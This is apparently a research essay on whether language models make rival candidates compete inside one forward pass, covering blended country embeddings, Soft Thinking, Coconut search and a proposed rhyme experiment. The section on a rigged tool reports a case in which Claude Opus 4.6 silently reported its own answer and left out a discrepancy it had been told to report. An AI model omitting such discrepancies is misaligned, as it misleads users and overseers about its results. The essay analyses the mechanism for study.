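The listing task would be the easiest to extend. At the first step, before the text contains any city, an experimenter could remove the early MLP contributions that support "Beijing" and measure what later layers add to the scores of "Shanghai", "Guangzhou" and a city outside China. If only the Chinese cities gained support, this would suggest that the answers compete directly, though a backup mechanism that strengthens all correct answers could produce the same pattern. It would help to weaken "Beijing" by different amounts and, in a separate run, weaken the information about China. A backup mechanism should respond to both changes, while direct competition should depend on the strength of "Beijing" itself.

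## Tests of whether candidates compete

Competition between candidates should leave traces inside the network before the output step. Any of three observations would be good evidence of it:

- Suppressing one candidate raises another's activation in later layers.
- Making one candidate suit the line better weakens a rival that suits the line as well as before.
- Weak candidates disappear before the output layers, and whether one survives depends on how strong the others are.

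A candidate's disappearance alone would not show competition, because a network can drop a weak candidate without comparing it with others. Suppose "habit" has a strength of 0.4. A layer that erases everything below 0.5 will remove it, whatever the strength of "rabbit". A layer that compares candidates might instead erase everything weaker than half the strongest one. It would keep "habit" when "rabbit" is at 0.6 and remove it when "rabbit" is at 2.

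The experimenter also has to measure each candidate's own strength, because ranks, like probabilities, are relative, and a word can fall in rank just because others have risen. A word-list experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* has this problem. When a list switched from eight animals to colours, colour words dominated the J-lens ranking after a single colour. In lists made of four blocks of 20 words, each category stayed in the readout throughout its block and dropped out within a few words of the next block's start.

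The readouts could show colours replacing animals even if the two categories don't compete. A word counted as present only if it ranked in the top 25, so colour words could push animal words below that cutoff without weakening them. The readouts also come from different commas, and once the list has switched to colours, an animal is less likely to come next, so the network may represent animals less for that reason alone.

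### A blend of two countries

The same researchers ran a better test, in which they made one word of the input ambiguous and followed it through the layers. A forward pass begins by looking up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", the researchers filled the gap with a blend of two countries' embeddings,

(1 − α)**e₁** + α**e₂**,

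and raised α from 0 to 1. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences.

To see which country the hidden state resembled, they located it on the straight line between the states that the two unblended countries produce in the same sentence and layer. If **h**(α) is the state for a given blend, its position is

s = (**h**(α) − **h**(0))·(**h**(1) − **h**(0)) / ‖**h**(1) − **h**(0)‖²,

which is 0 for the first country and 1 for the second. In a network that only added and scaled its inputs, s would equal α at every layer.

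In the early layers, s was roughly proportional to α. From about layer 38 (on a scale that runs to 100), s stayed near 0 or 1 and switched sharply between them at some value of α. Even for the most ambiguous blends, the distribution of outcomes across prompts had two peaks, one near each country. The J-lens results were similar. A few layers into the network, the J-lens ranked the country highly only for unblended inputs, but by layer 38 it also ranked one of the two countries highly for the most ambiguous blends.

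The additive null model, in which candidates affect each other only through the final softmax, does not easily explain this result. It could be modified by giving each country a fixed threshold, so that a country's representation survives only if its share of the blend exceeds that threshold. A single sharp switch would then require the two thresholds to add up to exactly 100% across many pairs and sentences. If both thresholds were 60%, neither country would survive between 40% and 60%, and if both were 40%, both countries would survive over that range. In either case, the state would sit somewhere in the middle of the line. If the stronger country removes the weaker one, a single switch follows without any coincidence. Normalisation can't produce the switch by itself either, because it leaves the ratio between the two countries unchanged.

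This is therefore good evidence that a language model can select between alternatives inside a forward pass. However, the alternatives are two readings of one input word. The sentence names one country, so at most one reading can be right, and keeping both is of little use. By contrast, the model produced "rabbit" and "habit" itself. Both would complete the rhyme, and the choice can wait until the end of the line. Ordinary text also never produces a blended embedding, so the network may be pulling an unfamiliar vector towards the nearest familiar word.

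The value of α at which the switch occurs could also show whether fit with the sentence affects which country the model selects. If it does, a country that suits the sentence better should be selected at a smaller share of the blend. That result would bring the experiment closer to a choice between plans, which should depend on their merit.

The experiment tests a prediction of global workspace theory, an account of how information becomes consciously accessible in the brain. According to the theory, brain activity caused by a strong enough stimulus suddenly amplifies itself and spreads, which neuroscientists call *ignition*. A stimulus at the threshold causes ignition on some trials, but on others the activity dies away. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the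 neural version of the theory, wrote that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated" because the language-model study had not established competitive, all-or-none entry into the workspace. They proposed testing stimuli of graded strength.

After the researchers added the blend experiment, Dehaene and Naccache noted that the later layers quickly settle on an all-or-none representation of one possibility. They concluded that the system has limited capacity, but left open whether its limits resemble those of the human workspace. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* described this part of the study as largely plausible, but expressed doubts about some details and suggested that some of the results might not hold in other models.

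Dehaene and Naccache also suggested asking a model to hold two concepts in mind at once, since competition for limited space should make this difficult. The J-lens researchers found that the model could represent two concepts at the same token position, and had trouble only when one of the two tasks was a multi-step calculation. Two concepts can evidently be active together, so the sharp selection between countries does not apply to everything in a hidden state.

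### When a tool returns the wrong answer

In a case from the NLA study, the model had calculated one of the rival answers itself and read the other in the text. A user gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which was rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately.

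Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first read the model's hidden states with an NLA. Its descriptions suggested that the model had computed 491 before calling the tool and later went back to that stored answer. An attribution graph supported this account. Features for "ends with 91" were active across the original problem, and when the model wrote its final answer, it attended to both the stored answer and the tool's result, but more strongly to the stored answer. The researchers say the "ends in 91" feature "outcompeted" an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's output.

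"Outcompeted" could just mean that one sum was larger, as in the additive null model. The published description would be accurate if the stored answer added more to the score of 491 than the tool's result added to the score of 492.

The two answers could also interact through attention, because they are at different positions and share a head's attention weight. If a head scores the stored answer one point above the tool's result, and other positions receive almost nothing, the two get 73% and 27% of the weight. Blocking attention to the stored answer would then raise the tool's share from 27% to nearly 100%, and the signal for 492 would grow inside the network. This interaction would be real, but attention imposes it on any two positions, whatever they contain.

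An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by suppressing the "ends in 91" features in the original problem and measuring the signal for 492 at the final position, once with attention free to change and once with the attention weights frozen. If the signal stayed the same in both runs, 491 had ranked first only because it had the larger sum. If the signal rose only when attention was free to change, that would point to competition for attention weight. If it rose in both runs, that would suggest that the features for 91 had been inhibiting those for 92.

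Written descriptions of hidden states cannot replace such a test. In the same study's test with rewards for even numbers, the researchers took the NLA descriptions to mean that the model was weighing odd and even answers and had not committed to either. But the model that writes the descriptions could describe any state in which both answers are active as weighing them.

### Feeding blended tokens back into a model

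Another line of research blends words at every step of a model's reasoning. Normally, a model picks one token, and the next pass starts from that token's embedding. In a method called Soft Thinking, the next pass starts from an average of many tokens' embeddings, weighted by their probabilities:

**e** = Σ p(w)**e**(w).

Its developers hoped that a model could follow several lines of reasoning at once if it never had to commit to one word.

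Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, tested this on three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. Averaged over eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, Soft Thinking scored 2 to 6 percentage points lower than ordinary sampling. To find out why, they compared the model's next prediction after a blend of tokens with its prediction after each of the two most likely tokens alone. Across nearly a million steps from QwQ-32B, the prediction after the blend was almost always close to the one after the most likely token, and often completely different from the one after the second most likely.

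In many of those steps the top token probably already had most of the weight, so the researchers also built balanced blends, weighted 60% and 40%, at points where the two leading tokens led to different continuations. At several layers, they used the logit lens to list the top ten words for the blend and the top five for each token alone. Over the first two or three layers, the blend's list overlapped increasingly with both single-token lists. After that, its overlap with the first token's list rose until it was complete, while its overlap with the second token's list fell. Wu and colleagues conclude that the forward pass prunes candidates.

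The additive null model can explain much of this. Suppose each token alone gives its own best continuation a score of 20 and the other token's best continuation a score of 0. If the network only averaged the two sets of scores, a 60–40 blend would give the two continuations scores of 12 and 8, which softmax would turn into probabilities of 98% and 2%. The output would look like that of the first token alone, even though the network had kept the second token at its full 40%. Ranks would also be misleading, because any word that the first token alone scores above about 13.3 would beat the second token's best continuation. The second token's words could therefore drop out of the top ten without any pruning.

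The country experiment avoids this problem because it measures the position of the hidden state rather than which words rank highest, so it is better evidence that networks prune blended inputs.

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, compared hidden states directly. In QwQ-32B, replacing a blend with its top token left the hidden states almost unchanged, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means the same direction. But on average, the weights in the blends that Soft Thinking produces were about as concentrated as a 95% to 5% split between two tokens, so we would expect a high similarity even if the network preserved every detail of the input.

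Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also tested Pythia-1B, a smaller open model, by mixing randomly chosen tokens with equal weights. The logit-lens distribution still narrowed sharply in the final layers, however many tokens they mixed. It stayed broad in a network with random weights, and the narrowing developed gradually during training. They infer that next-token training teaches a model to commit to one token in its last layers. That inference is reasonable for the output, but larger scores would also narrow the distribution without removing any alternative from the hidden state.

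### Several branches in a continuous thought

A model can also reason without producing words. In Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"), the final hidden state of one pass becomes the input of the next. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) studies this method on a search problem. The prompt lists a graph's one-way connections, a starting node and two possible destinations, only one of which can be reached from the start.

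They proved that a two-layer transformer can solve the problem by carrying every reachable node at once. After c steps, the continuous thought is

**t** = (1/√n) Σ **u**ᵥ,

where **u**ᵥ is the embedding of node v and the sum runs over the n nodes reachable within c steps. The next pass works as follows:

1. Attention finds every connection that leaves a node in the thought and adds the node at its far end.
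2. An MLP removes nodes whose weight is below a small threshold ε and gives all the others equal weight.
3. Normalisation returns the vector to its standard length.

When the search is over, the model checks which of the two destinations has the stronger signal in the thought and outputs that one.

The number of steps needed is at most the graph's diameter, which is the length of the longest of the shortest routes between its nodes. The best known method for a fixed-depth transformer that writes its reasoning as text needs a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of nodes.

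This construction is a clear example of holding several candidates in one vector without comparing them. The MLP checks each node's weight against ε, not against other nodes' weights, and gives all the nodes that pass equal weight. Attention and normalisation divide a limited total among the nodes, but neither depends on which node is more promising. The two destinations are compared only at the final readout, which chooses the stronger signal, and the additive null model requires no more than that.

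Zhu and colleagues found broadly similar behavior in a two-layer model they trained from scratch on problems that take three or four steps. The model solved nearly all of them, while a 12-layer model that reasoned in text solved 83%, and guessing would give 50%. The continuous thoughts were more similar to the embeddings of reachable nodes than to those of unreachable ones. However, the weights were far from equal. At the fourth step, connections on the best route received an average attention score of 2.23, compared with 0.61 for all connections leaving the edge of the search and 0.12 for those the search could not yet use.

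A branch's merit therefore affects how strongly the network represents it. This may be partly because the training examples always followed the best route, although a model trained towards randomly chosen nodes at the edge of the search behaved similarly. Neither result shows that a promising branch weakens the others. A node could gain strength because it leads towards one of the destinations in the prompt, while the other nodes stay unchanged. Testing this would require removing the leading branch from a thought and measuring the remaining branches in the next pass.

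These searches also span several passes. One vector holds many branches because each pass feeds its whole hidden state into the next. An ordinary language model feeds a single token into the next pass. It could store two rhymes at a newline for later use, but its training doesn't require it to search this way.

The amount of training matters less here than its kind. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues compared models that had learned ordinary language before Coconut training with models that learned the search task from scratch, and then took the continuous thoughts away:

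| Model | Accuracy with continuous thoughts | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, fine-tuned | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 2 layers, from scratch | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| 12 layers, from scratch | 91.2% | 34.1% |

The two groups did different versions of the task, so the results are best compared within each row. The fine-tuned models did not need their continuous thoughts. In GPT-2, the final answer dominated from the first step, which suggests the model computed it in a single pass and then copied it forward. In the models trained from scratch, the correct next node dominated each step, but wrong neighbours kept a substantial share.

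*Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) cites another negative result, from controlled experiments in which Coconut and a related method called CODI gained nothing from training on additional valid chains of reasoning for the same question. Training a model on several correct chains is evidently not enough to make it use them together.

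Zhu and colleagues found that small networks can learn to carry several branches when a task depends on it, while Wu and colleagues found that large models trained on ordinary text mostly follow the strongest word in a blend. These findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of models. Neither establishes what happens to two words that a pre-trained model has produced on its own.

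### An experiment on the couplet

The direct test is to suppress "rabbit" at the newline and measure "habit" in later layers, while varying how well each word suits the first line. No published study appears to have done this. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" but reported what the model wrote, and Hanna and Ameisen exchanged whole rhyme sounds. Maar and colleagues steered between "night" and "light" by strengthening one word and weakening the other at the same time.

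Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, measured how steering changed attention in Gemma 2 2B, a small model. The most responsive attention head changed its attention to the steered position by 0.046 when he suppressed the original rhyme and injected a new word, and by 0.0035 when he only injected the new word. He concludes that suppression "clears the channel" for the injected word.

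This sounds like competition, but addition would give the same figures if suppression alone changed attention by 0.0425. Telling the two apart requires a run with suppression alone. If the effects simply add, then

effect of both = effect of suppression + effect of injection,

and any shortfall or excess is evidence of an interaction. The comparison also comes from one prompt, and a correction to the paper notes that the effective position was the last token before the rhyme, not the newline.

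Jacopin points out in his later stress test that the features he suppressed were not active at the position where steering worked. Subtracting an inactive feature pushes the hidden state into a range it would not normally occupy, so it does not test what happens when an existing candidate is removed. The couplet experiment would also need his controls, which repeat the intervention with random features and with random directions of the same length.

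Results can also depend on the strength of the intervention. When Jacopin shifted a factual answer from one country towards another, the next one or two layers absorbed small shifts. A shift lasted only when it exceeded about 1.2 times the distance between the two countries' hidden states. Rhyme steering had no such threshold, and its effect on attention grew in proportion to its strength. Jacopin measured hidden states in the first case and attention in the second, so the contrast may partly reflect the different measurements. Still, an experiment at a single strength could miss an interaction that appears only beyond a threshold.

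Gemma-3-27B is probably the best open model for the test. *Where's the Plan?* found that it relies on the newline for its rhyme, and Maar and colleagues found some sign there of a preference for one specific word. The procedure could be:

1. Collect several dozen first lines that allow the same two endings, and sample second lines to confirm that the model uses both.
2. Find a separate direction for each word, and keep only the lines in which both words are active at the newline.
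3. At one layer, set "rabbit" to 0%, 50%, 100% and 150% of its usual strength, correcting for any overlap so that "habit" stays the same.
4. Measure "habit" at the newline in every later layer, along with a third rhyme and an unrelated word. Check that "rabbit" stays at its new strength.
5. Repeat with the roles of the two words exchanged.

Because the experimenter takes the measurements at the newline, in the same pass, the model has not yet written any words that could influence the result. A simple equation describes the main comparison. If r and h are the strengths of "rabbit" and "habit" just after the intervention, the strength of "habit" in a later layer is approximately

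h′ = c + mh − kr,

where c, m and k are constants to estimate from the data. The additive null model predicts that k is zero. Suppose instead that c is 0, m is 1 and k is 0.25. With r = 2 and h = 1, "habit" would have a later strength of 0.5, and removing "rabbit" would raise it to 1.

To vary how well the words fit, the experimenter can change the first line's subject and keep its rhyme. "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" favours "rabbit", while "He saw a cigarette and had to grab it" favours "habit". Ratings of fit should come from people or from a different model, since the tested model's own probabilities would already reflect any competition. Together, the two changes separate explanations that suppression alone might confuse:

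| Explanation | "Habit" as "rabbit" gets weaker | An unrelated word | When the first line suits "habit" better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive null model | Stays the same | Stays the same | "Habit" starts stronger but still does not respond |
| Normalisation | Rises slightly after rescaling | Rises by the same factor | "Habit" starts stronger and rises by a similar factor |
| Steady inhibition | Rises in proportion | Stays the same | "Habit" starts stronger and rises at the same rate |
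| Pruning by comparison | Stays near zero, then jumps | Stays the same | The jump comes while "rabbit" is still fairly strong |

Pruning by comparison would be the most convincing result, because the point at which "habit" returned would depend on the strength of both words. It would also most closely match the sharp switch between countries. A steady rise would be harder to interpret if the third rhyme rose as much as "habit", since a backup mechanism that strengthens every suitable rhyme could cause both increases.

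Even if "habit" did not change at the newline, the model might still compare the candidates at the end of the line, when attention retrieves them. Testing this would require repeating the measurements just before the last word, with the rest of the second line held fixed. Otherwise, suppressing "rabbit" could change the line to "His hunger was a powerful", which would itself favour "habit".
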